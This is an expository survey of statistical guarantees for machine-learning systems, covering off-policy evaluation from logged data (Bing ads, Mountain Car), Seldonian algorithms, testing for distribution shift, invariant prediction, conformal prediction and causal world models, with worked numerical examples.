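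They checked the estimates on a second, equally large stream of traffic, where they lowered the reserves by about 18%. The measured values closely matched the estimates for all three quantities. Revenue was the hardest to estimate, because a few highly competitive searches command high prices. On a third stream, they measured the effect of the random multipliers themselves, which slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements per page but had no statistically significant effect on clicks or revenue.

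This is good evidence because the check was a real change to a real product. However, it is one check at one setting, and an 18% cut is well inside the range that the random multipliers had explored. The uncertainty grew sharply outside that range.

They widened the range without collecting more data by using the fact that users see the advertisements on the page but never the reserves. Many different reserves produce the same page, so the analyst can compare how likely each policy was to produce that page, whichever reserve led to it. If a search has no eligible advertisements, the page is the same under every reserve and its weight is exactly 1. This method works only if the change affects the outcome solely through the page. It works for clicks, but revenue also depends on the prices the system charges, so the weights for revenue must also account for the prices of the clicked advertisements.

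The question at Bing included the condition "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", which Bottou and colleagues call an isolation assumption. To match it, they assigned individual page views to the experiment, regardless of the user. A permanent change can cause such reactions, because users who see too many irrelevant advertisements can learn to ignore all of them, and advertisers can change their bids. The researchers recommended watching for signs of this in other measures, such as human ratings of how relevant the advertisements are. They also derived a way to estimate how advertisers would respond to a very small change once everyone had adjusted, but wrote that the wider programme, which includes users and other parties, had not been fully carried out.

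### Rare choices, missing choices and hidden causes

A few records with very large weights can dominate an estimate and make it unstable. To limit this, Bottou and colleagues use clipping. They choose a maximum weight, discard every record above it, and calculate how much the discarded records could add to the estimate. If results lie between 0 and M, and the remaining weights average W, the true value lies between the clipped estimate and the clipped estimate plus M × (1 − W), apart from ordinary sampling error.

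In the example with two advertisements, a maximum weight of 5 discards every record of b. The clipped estimate is 10/1,000 = 0.01 and W is 0.1, so the new policy's click rate is between 0.01 and 0.91. This range is very wide, but it is correct when all the evidence about b has been discarded. The width of the range is separate from sampling error. More logs from the same policy would reduce the sampling error, but the system has to show b more often to narrow the range.

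Now suppose that the old policy never showed b. Every record has a weight of 0.1, and with a click rate of 10% the plain estimate is 0.01. None of the weights is large, so the analyst cannot spot the problem from them. The clipping formula again gives a range of 0.01 to 0.91, which is correct because the logs contain no data on b, so the new policy's click rate cannot be identified from them.

Another common remedy, self-normalisation, divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by the number of records. This often makes estimates much steadier. If b had come up 120 times by luck, with the same click rates, the plain estimate would rise to 0.172, while the normalised one would be 0.146. But if the old policy never showed b, the normalised estimate for a policy that shows b nine times out of ten is 0.10, the click rate of a. Bottou and colleagues warned of such errors where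 the old policy explored too little.

In doubly robust estimation, the analyst also predicts the result of every choice, averages those predictions under the new policy, and then uses the weighted logs only to correct the predictions' errors. If a model predicts click rates of 0.10 for a and 0.14 for b, the prediction for the new policy is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.136. The logs contain one more click on b than predicted, and that click has a weight of 9, so the correction is 9/1,000 and the final estimate is 0.145. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the logged probabilities are right.

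The gain in precision depends on how predictable the results are. In this example the interval becomes only about 7% narrower, because even a model with the exact click rate cannot predict which users will click. The gain is larger when something predictable causes most of the variation. At Bing, clicks varied far more over a day than between two versions of the system, and a predictor that uses only the time of day can remove much of that noise from the comparison.

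None of these techniques helps if a hidden cause influenced the old policy's choices. Suppose the old system showed b to the 10% of users who were keen to buy, instead of picking at random. These users click 15% of the time whichever advertisement they see, and everybody else clicks 10% of the time. The logs look the same as before, with 90 clicks in 900 and 15 in 100, so an analyst who assumes random choices again gets 0.145. The new policy would actually get 0.105, like every other policy, because the choice of advertisement makes no difference.

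Bottou and colleagues found a similar puzzle in three hours of Bing's logs. Users clicked on the second advertisement on 7.5% of pages where the system rated the top one highly, and on 6.2% of the others, which suggested that a strong top advertisement helped the one below it. When they split the pages by the system's rating of the second advertisement, the pattern reversed in both groups (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). The most likely explanation is that people who are shopping click more on everything. The groups were small, about 4,000 pages in all, and chance could explain these differences. The figures therefore illustrate the problem but don't prove that it occurred. Splitting the data further would not settle the question, because another hidden cause could reverse the pattern again. If the system draws its choice at random and logs the probability, no hidden cause can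 have influenced the draw.

### From an estimate to a contract

An estimate is not yet a guarantee, and choosing the policy with the highest estimate makes matters worse. Of many candidates, the one that looks best is often one that the logs say little about and that got lucky. Bottou and colleagues therefore tuned a later version of the auction, on 12 million pages, by comparing the values that each setting could be trusted to reach. A developer can go further and refuse to release a new policy unless such a lower bound is above the old policy's performance. In the form used earlier for sorting, the contract is

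```
replace (old policy, new policy)
require   the log gives the true probability of every choice
          future cases come from the same source as the logged ones
ensure    the chance of accepting a policy worse than the old one is at most 5%
```

This contract is better than the object recogniser's because the developer can satisfy the first "require" line by design. The second line is the usual assumption that the world stays the same.

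In the example with two advertisements, the usual one-sided 95% lower bound on the estimate of 0.145 is 0.088. This is below 0.105, so the developer keeps the old policy. With 4,000 logs and the same click rates, the bound would be 0.117 and the new policy would pass. These bounds assume that the average of the weighted results follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without that assumption, but the bound depends on the largest possible weighted result, which is 9. With that bound, the developer would need about 76,000 logs for the new policy to pass.

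The difference becomes enormous when a policy makes a series of choices, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each step. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a program must drive a weak car out of a valley. They allowed 20 steps per run and scored each run between 0 and 1. A single weighted score could in principle exceed a billion, although the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316 and the average was 0.191. From those runs, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the new policy scores at least −5,831,000, which is useless because no policy can score below zero.

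Their own bound rests on the observation that cutting large values down to a ceiling c can only lower an average. A lower bound on the average of the reduced values is therefore also a lower bound on the true average. If m is the mean of the n reduced values and s² is their variance, the bound at confidence 1 − δ is

m − √(2 s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Lowering the ceiling shrinks the last term but discards real performance. The best ceiling here was around 100. The analyst has to choose it without looking at the data used for the bound, so Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the runs to choose it. Bottou and colleagues had set their maximum weight after looking at the data, and admitted that the theory does not allow this. With the new method, the guaranteed score from the same 100,000 runs was 0.154, not far below the average of 0.191.

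A companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), made the bound part of a learning algorithm. The user sets the lowest acceptable performance and the acceptable risk δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the logged runs to find a promising policy and tests only that policy on the rest. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The split matters because testing two bad policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing, can give a 10% chance of accepting one of them.

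Thomas and colleagues tried three versions of the test. The strict one uses the bound above. The t-test and bootstrap versions are approximate but need fewer runs; the bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. On Mountain Car, the strict version found its first improvement after 900 runs, or 400 when the algorithm kept its search close to the old policy. The bootstrap version needed as few as 50. All three were allowed to accept a bad policy 5% of the time, but they did so in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never on a simple grid puzzle or a marketing problem built from a large company's data. The marketing result covers only ten trials, so it is weak evidence about a 5% risk.

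The 5% limit applies to the share of bad policies that pass the test. The share of accepted policies that are bad can be much higher. Suppose 100 companies each test one policy, and 90 of those policies are bad. If the test passes 5% of the bad policies and half of the ten good ones, it accepts four or five bad policies and five good ones. Nearly half of the accepted policies are then bad, even though the test stayed within its 5% limit.

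The risk also builds up if a developer repeats the procedure, as most companies would. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ after a reader, Dohyun Kim, spotted the mistake. At 5% per round, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. A developer who wants a total risk of at most 5% over 100 rounds has to run each test at 0.05%, which takes a little more than twice as much data per test. In their experiments with repeated updates, the researchers also reused test data that had already influenced which policies they tried next. They judged the effect to be small, but it means the proof strictly covers those experiments only up to the first change of policy.

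### Seldonian algorithms

The contract so far protects only against a drop in the score that the system is trying to maximise, but users often care about other outcomes too. A hospital may want better average control of blood sugar without making dangerous lows more frequent. The usual approach is to subtract a penalty from the score for each low. The user then has to guess how large the penalty should be, and the algorithm may still return a policy that makes lows more common.

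In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a general form for such contracts. Let D be the data, a(D) the model that algorithm a produces from them, and g a measure of bad behaviour that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. The designer of the algorithm has to guarantee that

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user supplies g and δ, and may add several such conditions. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that satisfies them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. If its proof relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as a normal distribution, they call it quasi-Seldonian. The condition applies to the algorithm rather than to any one model, because only the data the algorithm receives are random. The user must be able to recognise bad behaviour in the data, but does not need to know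 how any particular model behaves. In Meyer's terms, this moves work from the client to the supplier.

The algorithm works much like the one for policies. It uses one part of the data to pick a candidate that is predicted to pass, tests that candidate on the other part, and returns either the candidate or "No Solution Found". An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would keep this contract, just as Hoare's division program is correct by definition whenever it runs for ever. The experiments therefore have to measure how often the algorithm returns something useful as well as how often it breaks the condition.

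The first experiment used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their average grades over three semesters from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The researchers then required a probability of about 95% that the average errors for men and women would differ by no more than 0.05 grade points. Two quasi-Seldonian versions of linear regression met this condition.

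In a second task, predicting whether a student's average would be above 3.0, they tried five definitions of fairness in turn, over 250 trials. The Seldonian methods satisfied all five without losing much accuracy, although they needed a reasonable amount of data before they returned anything. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition.

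The third experiment concerned type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a patient calculates how much insulin to inject, and too much causes low blood sugar, which can lead to a coma or death. The Seldonian algorithm adjusted the formula for a simulated patient by applying importance weights to logs from the old formula, and it was required not to make low blood sugar more common. A nearly identical standard algorithm without the safety test often proposed formulas that made low blood sugar more common, even though its score included a penalty for it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with between one and five months of data.

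Two hundred trials without a failure would be unlikely if the true failure rate were much above 1.5%, so the algorithm met its guarantee by a wide margin. But the patient was a simulation that satisfied the "require" lines by construction, and Thomas and colleagues say that the formulas are not for clinical use. If a real patient takes up running or falls ill, last month's logs no longer reflect how their body responds. The policy-improvement paper says that its guarantees are only approximate if the process that generates the data changes, and that advertisers often retrain every day for that reason.

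The condition also applies only to averages, so it permits a dangerous low on any given day as long as lows do not become more common overall. It covers only the harm that the user thought of. Thomas and colleagues treat unanticipated bad behaviour as a separate problem and refer readers to Amodei and colleagues.

### Logs from language models

A language model seems ideal for this method. It writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it has just computed. The operator can log those probabilities, then run a new model over the same replies to compute how likely it would have been to write them. The probabilities of users' reactions cancel out of the weights, as they did at Bing, so nobody has to model the users.

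The trouble is length. Suppose that at certain points in a reply the old model chooses between two words with equal probability, and the new model prefers one of them by 60 to 40. The weight at each such point is 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight is 1.04. Over a whole reply these averages multiply, and the effective sample size shrinks by the same factor:

| Such choices per reply | Effective sample size of a million logged replies |
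|---|---|
| 20 | about 456,000 |
| 200 | about 390 |
| 300 | about 8 |

A modest difference in style between two equally helpful models can therefore make even a very large log almost useless. Clipping leaves a wide range of possible values, for the same reason as in the two-advertisement example.

The lesson from Bing about what users can see partly applies here. If a model writes 300 tokens of reasoning and then approves or rejects a loan, and the applicant learns only the decision, the right weight is the ratio of the two models' probabilities of that decision. Those probabilities are usually far less extreme than the ones for the full text. But a decision's probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, so the operator has to estimate it by running each model many times on the same application. This shortcut isn't available when users read the whole reply.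 The operator can instead have a second model predict how users would rate each new reply, and use the logs to correct the predictions. But if the weights are extreme, the correction is too noisy to remove much of the prediction error, and the result is only as good as the predictions.

Many services exclude unlikely tokens before drawing one, so a reply that the new model would often write may have had no chance of appearing in the old logs. Some services always choose the most likely token, which removes the randomness. The operator can then learn from the logs only about cases where the new model would have written the same reply as the old one, and where the change therefore made no difference.

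## Guarantees that survive a change of distribution

The methods for evaluating a policy from logs all assume that future cases come from the same source as the logged ones. To drop that assumption, a developer has to name something else that stays the same when the distribution changes. Ideally, the developer could check this new assumption with the data available once the system is in use, which are usually inputs without labels.

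### Identical distributions

The strongest assumption is that p\* equals p0. If it holds, everything measured on the test set carries over, including the error rate. A buyer could try to check the assumption by comparing a sample of the training inputs with a sample of their own inputs.

Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many samples this takes when the inputs have k possible values. They measure the difference between two distributions p and q by adding up |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all values i. To tell identical distributions from ones that differ by at least ε, and to be right two times in three, the best possible test needs as many samples as the larger of

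k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and k^(1/2) / ε²,

up to a constant factor.

For a mix of 1,000 product categories and ε = 0.1, the larger number is about 3,200, which a shop can easily collect. Images require far more samples. A picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2^100 possible values, or about 10^30, and the formula gives around 10^20 samples even if ε is large. The number of possible colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for recognisers, has more than 362,000 digits.

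The test of Chan and colleagues counts how often each value i occurs in the two samples. If the counts are Xᵢ and Yᵢ, it adds up

((Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ) / (Xᵢ + Yᵢ)

and reports a difference if the total is large. A value that occurs once in one sample and never in the other contributes (1 − 1 − 0)/1 = 0. Photographs practically never repeat pixel for pixel, so the total is zero for almost any two collections, and the test would report that holiday snaps and X-rays have the same distribution.

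A buyer would also accept a small difference instead of exact equality, but a test that accepts small differences and rejects large ones needs about k / log k samples, which is more than a test for exact equality needs.

These figures are worst cases, for distributions without any structure. *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama, 2016) studies distributions on continuous data and finds that the difficulty still grows with the number of dimensions, though its test can do better if the data occupy only a few of them. In practice, developers compare summaries such as brightness. These comparisons catch many shifts, and a failed one refutes the assumption. Passing them does not confirm it, because two sets of pictures can match on every summary and still differ in something the model relies on.

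### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the input distribution p\*(x) may differ from p0(x), but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays fixed, so p\*(y | x) = p0(y | x). The developer can then give each labelled training case the importance weight p\*(x)/p0(x) and estimate the error rate on the new inputs without any new labels.

Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 patients, of whom 200 were sick. A cough was recorded for 180 of the sick patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones. A model classifies everyone with a cough as sick and everyone else as healthy, so it is wrong about 100 patients, or 10%. Then the share of patients who cough rises from 26% to 50%. Under covariate shift, each recorded patient with a cough is weighted by 0.50/0.26 and everyone else by 0.50/0.74, which gives an estimated error rate of 16.7%.

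The clinic can see that more patients are coughing, but the error rate depends on why:

| Reason for the extra coughs | What stays the same | Patients who are sick | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic advertises for people with coughs | How many coughing patients are sick | 36% | 16.7% |
| An epidemic | How many sick people, and how many healthy people, cough | 50% | 10% |
| Smoke from a fire makes healthy people cough | How many people are sick, and how many of those cough | 20% | 34% |

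Only the advertising is covariate shift. The epidemic is label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changes but the distribution of inputs for each answer does not. All three cases produce the same unlabelled data, so the clinic cannot determine from those data which error rate it has.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this in general in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If the classifier can be anything, its accuracy on new data is identifiable only when the assumptions about the shift determine p\*(y | x). Estimating how well a model does is therefore as hard as finding the best model. Some assumption about the shift is still needed, but it can be weaker than covariate shift. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) identifies the best predictor even when neither covariate shift nor label shift holds, because the distribution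 of a hidden cause of both x and y, such as the demographics of a hospital's patients, has changed.

The covariate shift assumption also helps only if the training data contain the kinds of input that occur in use. Suppose every training input is an even number with the answer "no", and every new input is an odd number from the same range with the answer "yes". The assumption holds because no input has two different answers, but a model that always answers "no" is right on all the training data and wrong on every new input. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a failure of this kind that occurs even though the two distributions are close by a standard measure.

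Garg and colleagues still proposed a usable estimate, based on the model's confidence. Using labelled data from the old source, the developer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate on that data. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate in use. Across many image and text datasets, this estimate was two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method works when a model becomes less confident as it makes more errors, which was not true of the speech recognisers that Amodei and colleagues described.

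### Learners that can refuse

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, built the check into the learning algorithm. The algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs, and either returns a classifier or rejects. Its contract, in the simplest case, is

```
learn (labelled training data, unlabelled new inputs)
require   one rule from a known family is right for both sets of inputs
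          the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve
ensure    if the algorithm accepts, the error rate on new inputs is at most ε
          if the inputs have not shifted, the algorithm accepts
```

with each "ensure" line holding with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The last line rules out an algorithm that always refuses, which the Seldonian definition allowed.

One version compares the moments of the training inputs with those of the new inputs. Moments are the averages of the inputs, their squares, their pairwise products, and so on up to some degree. If the moments match, the algorithm fits a polynomial to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. Two polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs therefore nearly agree on the new ones. For this family of rules,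 the algorithm only has to check that the moments match, not that the distributions are equal.

The method works for linear threshold rules, decision trees and some other simple families, but not for everything a computer can learn. Klivans and colleagues showed that, for convex sets, any such learner needs time exponential in the number of inputs d, whereas ordinary learning takes time roughly exponential in √d. None of these results covers a neural network trained on photographs.

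If no rule in the family is right for both sets, the guarantee weakens by a multiple of λ, the smallest sum of old and new error that any single rule in the family can achieve. Klivans and colleagues proved that no learner of this kind can avoid this. Since λ depends on the missing labels, the developer again has to assume part of the contract without checking it.

These early algorithms were also allowed to reject because of a tiny shift, a defect that *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) addresses. A related learner, called a PQ learner, accepts or refuses each input separately. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) defines its guarantee as a limit on the share of all inputs that the learner both accepts and gets wrong. If the limit is 2%, a learner that answers only 2% of new inputs may get all of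 those answers wrong.

### Partially specified models

The linear example of a partially specified model was y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v with E[v | x] = 0. Since v averages zero at every x, however large the noise is, x × v also averages zero. The developer can therefore look for the w that makes x × (y − wx) average zero in the training data. With a single input, this gives w = Σxy / Σx².

Suppose a robot uses y units of charge to carry x boxes, and the records (x, y) are (1, 1.5), (1, 2.5), (2, 3) and (2, 5). Fitting y = wx by least squares gives w = 20/10 = 2, so the prediction for ten boxes is 20 units. The noise is twice as large for two boxes as for one, but this does not harm the prediction.

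The developer can partly test this assumption. If the charge grew with the square of the load, the records would average 1 unit for one box and 4 for two. The formula would give w = 1.8, and the errors would average −0.8 for one box and +0.4 for two, which would show that the assumption is false. However, a relation that is straight up to two boxes and curves afterwards would pass the test, and the developer would have no warning that the prediction for ten boxes was wrong.

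*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) uses the same kind of reasoning to estimate a trained model's error rate from unlabelled data, even on a distribution very different from the training data. The method assumes that the input splits into three parts that are independent of one another once the correct answer is known.

Suppose a camera, a microphone and a heat sensor each judge whether a room is occupied, with accuracies a, b and c that are the same for occupied and empty rooms. Two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which for the camera and the microphone means that

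2 × P(agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

If the camera and microphone agree in 74% of rooms, the camera and heat sensor in 66%, and the microphone and heat sensor in 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a = 0.9, and the same method gives b = 0.8 and c = 0.7. Nobody has to look inside a room to calculate these values. With only two detectors, there would be one equation for two unknowns.

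The equation also allows 2a − 1 = −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. We can't tell from unlabelled data whether "occupied" and "empty" have swapped meanings, so Steinhardt and Liang calculate the lowest error rate among such relabellings, which they call the optimistic risk. Their theorem covers any number of possible answers, unequal errors and several measures of confidence. The number of samples needed grows roughly as the cube of the number of answers in practice, but doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so the method avoids the astronomical sample sizes needed to compare whole distributions.

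The calculation assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently. Suppose that in a fifth of the rooms a warm television, with somebody talking on the screen, fools all three detectors, and that the accuracies above apply to the other rooms. The camera is then right in 72% of rooms, but the calculation gives 91% because it counts shared mistakes as agreement on the truth. With only three yes-or-no detectors, there is no spare equation for checking the assumption. A fourth would provide a second estimate of the camera's accuracy, and if it were right in 60% of ordinary rooms, that estimate would be 90%. The two estimates would nearly match even though both are far from the true 72%, so even a testable assumption may be hard to refute.

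### Underspecification

The linear model has a unique best w only if the training inputs vary enough. Suppose the robot has always carried exactly one bottle of water with each box. A model that assigns 2 units to each box and a model that assigns 2 units to each bottle then fit the records equally well. For ten boxes and no bottles, the first model predicts 20 units and the second predicts 0. A test set from the same source cannot distinguish the two models, because it also contains one bottle per box.

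D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google called this underspecification in 2020 and looked for it in large models. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which was chosen arbitrarily. The copies' accuracy was nearly the same on the usual test set but varied much more on stress tests, such as pictures with altered contrast or coarser pixels. Models for detecting eye disease behaved similarly on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

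A contract therefore has to cover either a particular trained model or every model that the training procedure might return. If a company retrains with a new seed and gets the same test score, the new model may still do worse under stress. Stress tests can reveal the difference, but only if they include the conditions in which the two models behave differently.

### Rules that hold in every environment

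Data from several sources can help a developer choose among models that fit equally well. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, an overview of reliable machine learning, describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. It did well on data from the hospital where it was trained but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. If the developer had trained it on data from several hospitals, an input whose relation to the diagnosis changed between hospitals would have stood out. This method assumes that the relation between the right inputs and the answer is the same in every environment, including future ones, while everything else may change.

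Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, turns this into a statistical test. For every subset of the inputs, the developer fits a model and tests whether its errors have the same distribution in all environments. The method returns the inputs that belong to every subset that passed. If the environments do not act directly on y, and the form of the model is right, there is a 95% chance that every input it returns is a direct cause of y. It often returns no inputs. This happens, for instance, when y has the same distribution in every environment, because the empty subset then passes and contains no inputs. If every subset fails, this shows that an assumption is false. A pass does not prove that the relation will hold in the next environment.

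Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues published a few years later, protects only against shifts like those already seen, up to a chosen strength. It splits a linear model's squared error into a part that varies with the environment and a remainder, and multiplies the environmental part by a number γ. Suppose model A has an environmental part of 0.2 and a remainder of 1.0, and model B has 0.05 and 1.3. At γ = 1, which is ordinary regression, A has the lower total, 1.2 compared with 1.35. At γ = 10, B has the lower total, 1.8 compared with 3.0. The totals are equal at γ = 2, so the developer should prefer B if future shifts could be more than twice as strong, in squared size, as those between the training environments.

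This is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes as minimising the largest error over a stated set of distributions. That set is the "require" line of the contract. Stating the set helps, but the developer still cannot test whether the next distribution will fall inside it.

Neither method suits images, where no single pixel is a cause of the answer. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a network to compute features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. In their test, handwritten digits were labelled low or high, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Each digit was also coloured, and the colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time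 in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training relied on colour and was right about 17% of the time in the test environment, compared with about 67% for invariant risk minimisation.

The theory was less encouraging. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2020 that, even in a simple linear setting, the method can fail unless there are more environments than misleading features. Two environments are enough when colour is the only misleading feature, but a medical image may have thousands, and few datasets cover thousands of hospitals. In nonlinear cases, they found models that look almost perfectly invariant on the training environments but behave like ordinary models elsewhere. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues found in 2021 that the practical version of the method, which replaces the exact condition with a penalty, can select the wrong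 model even with unlimited data.

The experiments agreed with the theory. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, released DomainBed, which compares methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods, none of which beat it by more than one percentage point on average. The results depended heavily on how the developer chose the settings. Tuning a method on the test environment can make it look good, but in real use that environment is unknown. The results show that a method designed for invariance does not guarantee it, but they don't refute the idea of invariance, because most of the datasets don't isolate one misleading feature as the coloured digits do.

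Newer systems still have this problem. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) is a platform for testing networks that predict how a scene will develop and use those predictions to plan actions. It measures the effect of controlled shifts, though it does not compare invariance methods. For most models, planning success dropped sharply after mild changes to the image. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, a model's prediction error was also a poor guide to whether its plan would work. The errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even under strong shifts, so an operator who watched only prediction error would miss many failures.

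Saria and Subbaswamy recommend stating the invariance in advance. The developer draws a causal diagram of how the data arise and marks the parts that may change, such as a hospital's policy on whom to X-ray. An algorithm uses this diagram as an "invariance specification" to choose which parts of the process to model, so that the predictions do not depend on the marked parts. In the example of the clinic with the coughing patients, a developer who marked the causes of coughs in healthy people would have foreseen the problem with the smoke. The diagram is an assumption like the others, but a doctor can read it and object to it.

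### Conformal prediction

The methods so far try to keep a model accurate. A developer can also make a weaker guarantee, that a range of answers will contain the right one with a stated probability. Split conformal prediction provides this guarantee for any trained model.

Suppose a robot estimates its distance from a person, and the developer has 99 recorded cases with measured distances that played no part in training. The developer calculates the error in each case, sorts the 99 errors by size, and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.4 metres. From then on the robot reports its estimate plus or minus 0.4 metres. The full contract is

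```
distance range (picture)
require   the new case and the 99 recorded cases are exchangeable
ensure    the range contains the true distance with probability at least 90%
```

Cases are exchangeable if every order is equally likely, which is true of independent draws from one distribution. If the cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among the old ones. It is no larger than the 90th smallest old error at 90 of those ranks, which proves the guarantee. For n recorded cases and a permitted miss rate α, the developer ranks the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof needs no assumption about the model, but a bad model has large errors and therefore wide ranges.

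The 90% is an average over both the choice of recorded cases and the new cases. With 99 recorded cases, the true rate for one particular set is typically about three percentage points above or below 90%. The rate can also vary between kinds of new case. Suppose 90 of the recorded pictures were taken by day and 9 at night, and every error at night is larger than every error by day. The 90th smallest error is then the largest daytime error, so the ranges contain the truth in about 99% of daytime cases and never at night.

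If the developer knows which groups matter, a separate calculation for each group fixes this. With nine night pictures, 90% of (9 + 1) is 9, so the developer takes the largest of the nine errors. Promising 90% for each individual picture is impossible without stronger assumptions. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, showed that, for continuous inputs, any method that guarantees this for every distribution must give ranges of infinite average width.

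Exchangeability is almost as strong an assumption as identical distributions, and it fails in the same way. If the robot moves to a building where half of the pictures are taken at night, the contract's 90% coverage falls to just under 50%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues adapted the method to covariate shift in 2019 by giving the recorded errors importance weights. If a tenth of the old pictures and half of the new ones were taken at night, each daytime error has weight 0.5/0.9 and each night error 0.5/0.1. The 90 daytime errors weigh 50 in total, the 9 night errors weigh 45, and the method assigns the new case's own weight, 5 at night, to an error larger than any on record. To reach 90 out of 100, the developer has to set the range by the eighth smallest of the nine night errors. The resulting ranges cover every daytime case and 80% of night cases, an average of 90%. This works only if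 the developer knows the weights and if errors at night are as large as they used to be.

Gibbs and Candès removed the assumption about the world altogether in 2021, for systems that learn the right answer after each prediction. Their method adjusts the miss rate αₜ that it uses at step t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the range missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, every miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens later ranges, and every hit raises it by 0.0005. The two balance at nine hits per miss. Starting from 0.1, the share of misses over T steps differs from 10% by at most 181/T, which is less than two percentage points after 10,000 steps. This holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an enemy chooses.

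The guarantee is weak because it assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. After a sudden change, the robot's range could miss the true distance 23 times in a row before αₜ fell below zero and the range became infinitely wide. A useless system that repeatedly reported nine infinite ranges followed by an empty one would also miss exactly 10% of the time. The method also cannot run unless someone measures the true distances.

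### What robustness to every shift requires

A developer might want a system that makes good decisions under every kind of shift, rather than handling each kind separately. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that such a system must have learned how its environment works. They measure its performance by its regret, the gap between its policy's average score and that of the best possible policy in the shifted environment.

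Suppose a robot must choose between a wet-floor and a dry-floor driving mode before it sees the floor, and scores 1 if the mode fits and 0 if it doesn't. The floor is normally wet 20% of the time. An investigator gives the robot a description of a shift in which somebody pours water on the floor with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The chance of a wet floor is then q + (1 − q) × 0.2. A robot with no regret switches to wet-floor mode when this passes one half, at q = 0.375. Anyone who sees it switch there can solve for the 20% without looking at the floor. The investigator can then add to the description that somebody has mopped. If the switching point moves, mopping affects whether the floor is wet.

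Richens and Everitt extended this kind of questioning to the whole environment. Their algorithm uses the system's choices under enough shifts to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for everything that influences the score. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the intuition by working backwards from the score. To control the score under disturbances, a system must account for what affects the score, then for what affects those things, and so on.

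If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. A robot with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch modes anywhere between a 45% and a 55% chance of a wet floor, so the investigator would put the normal chance somewhere between 11% and 27%. Weak causal links may disappear from the diagram. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out a policy with low regret.

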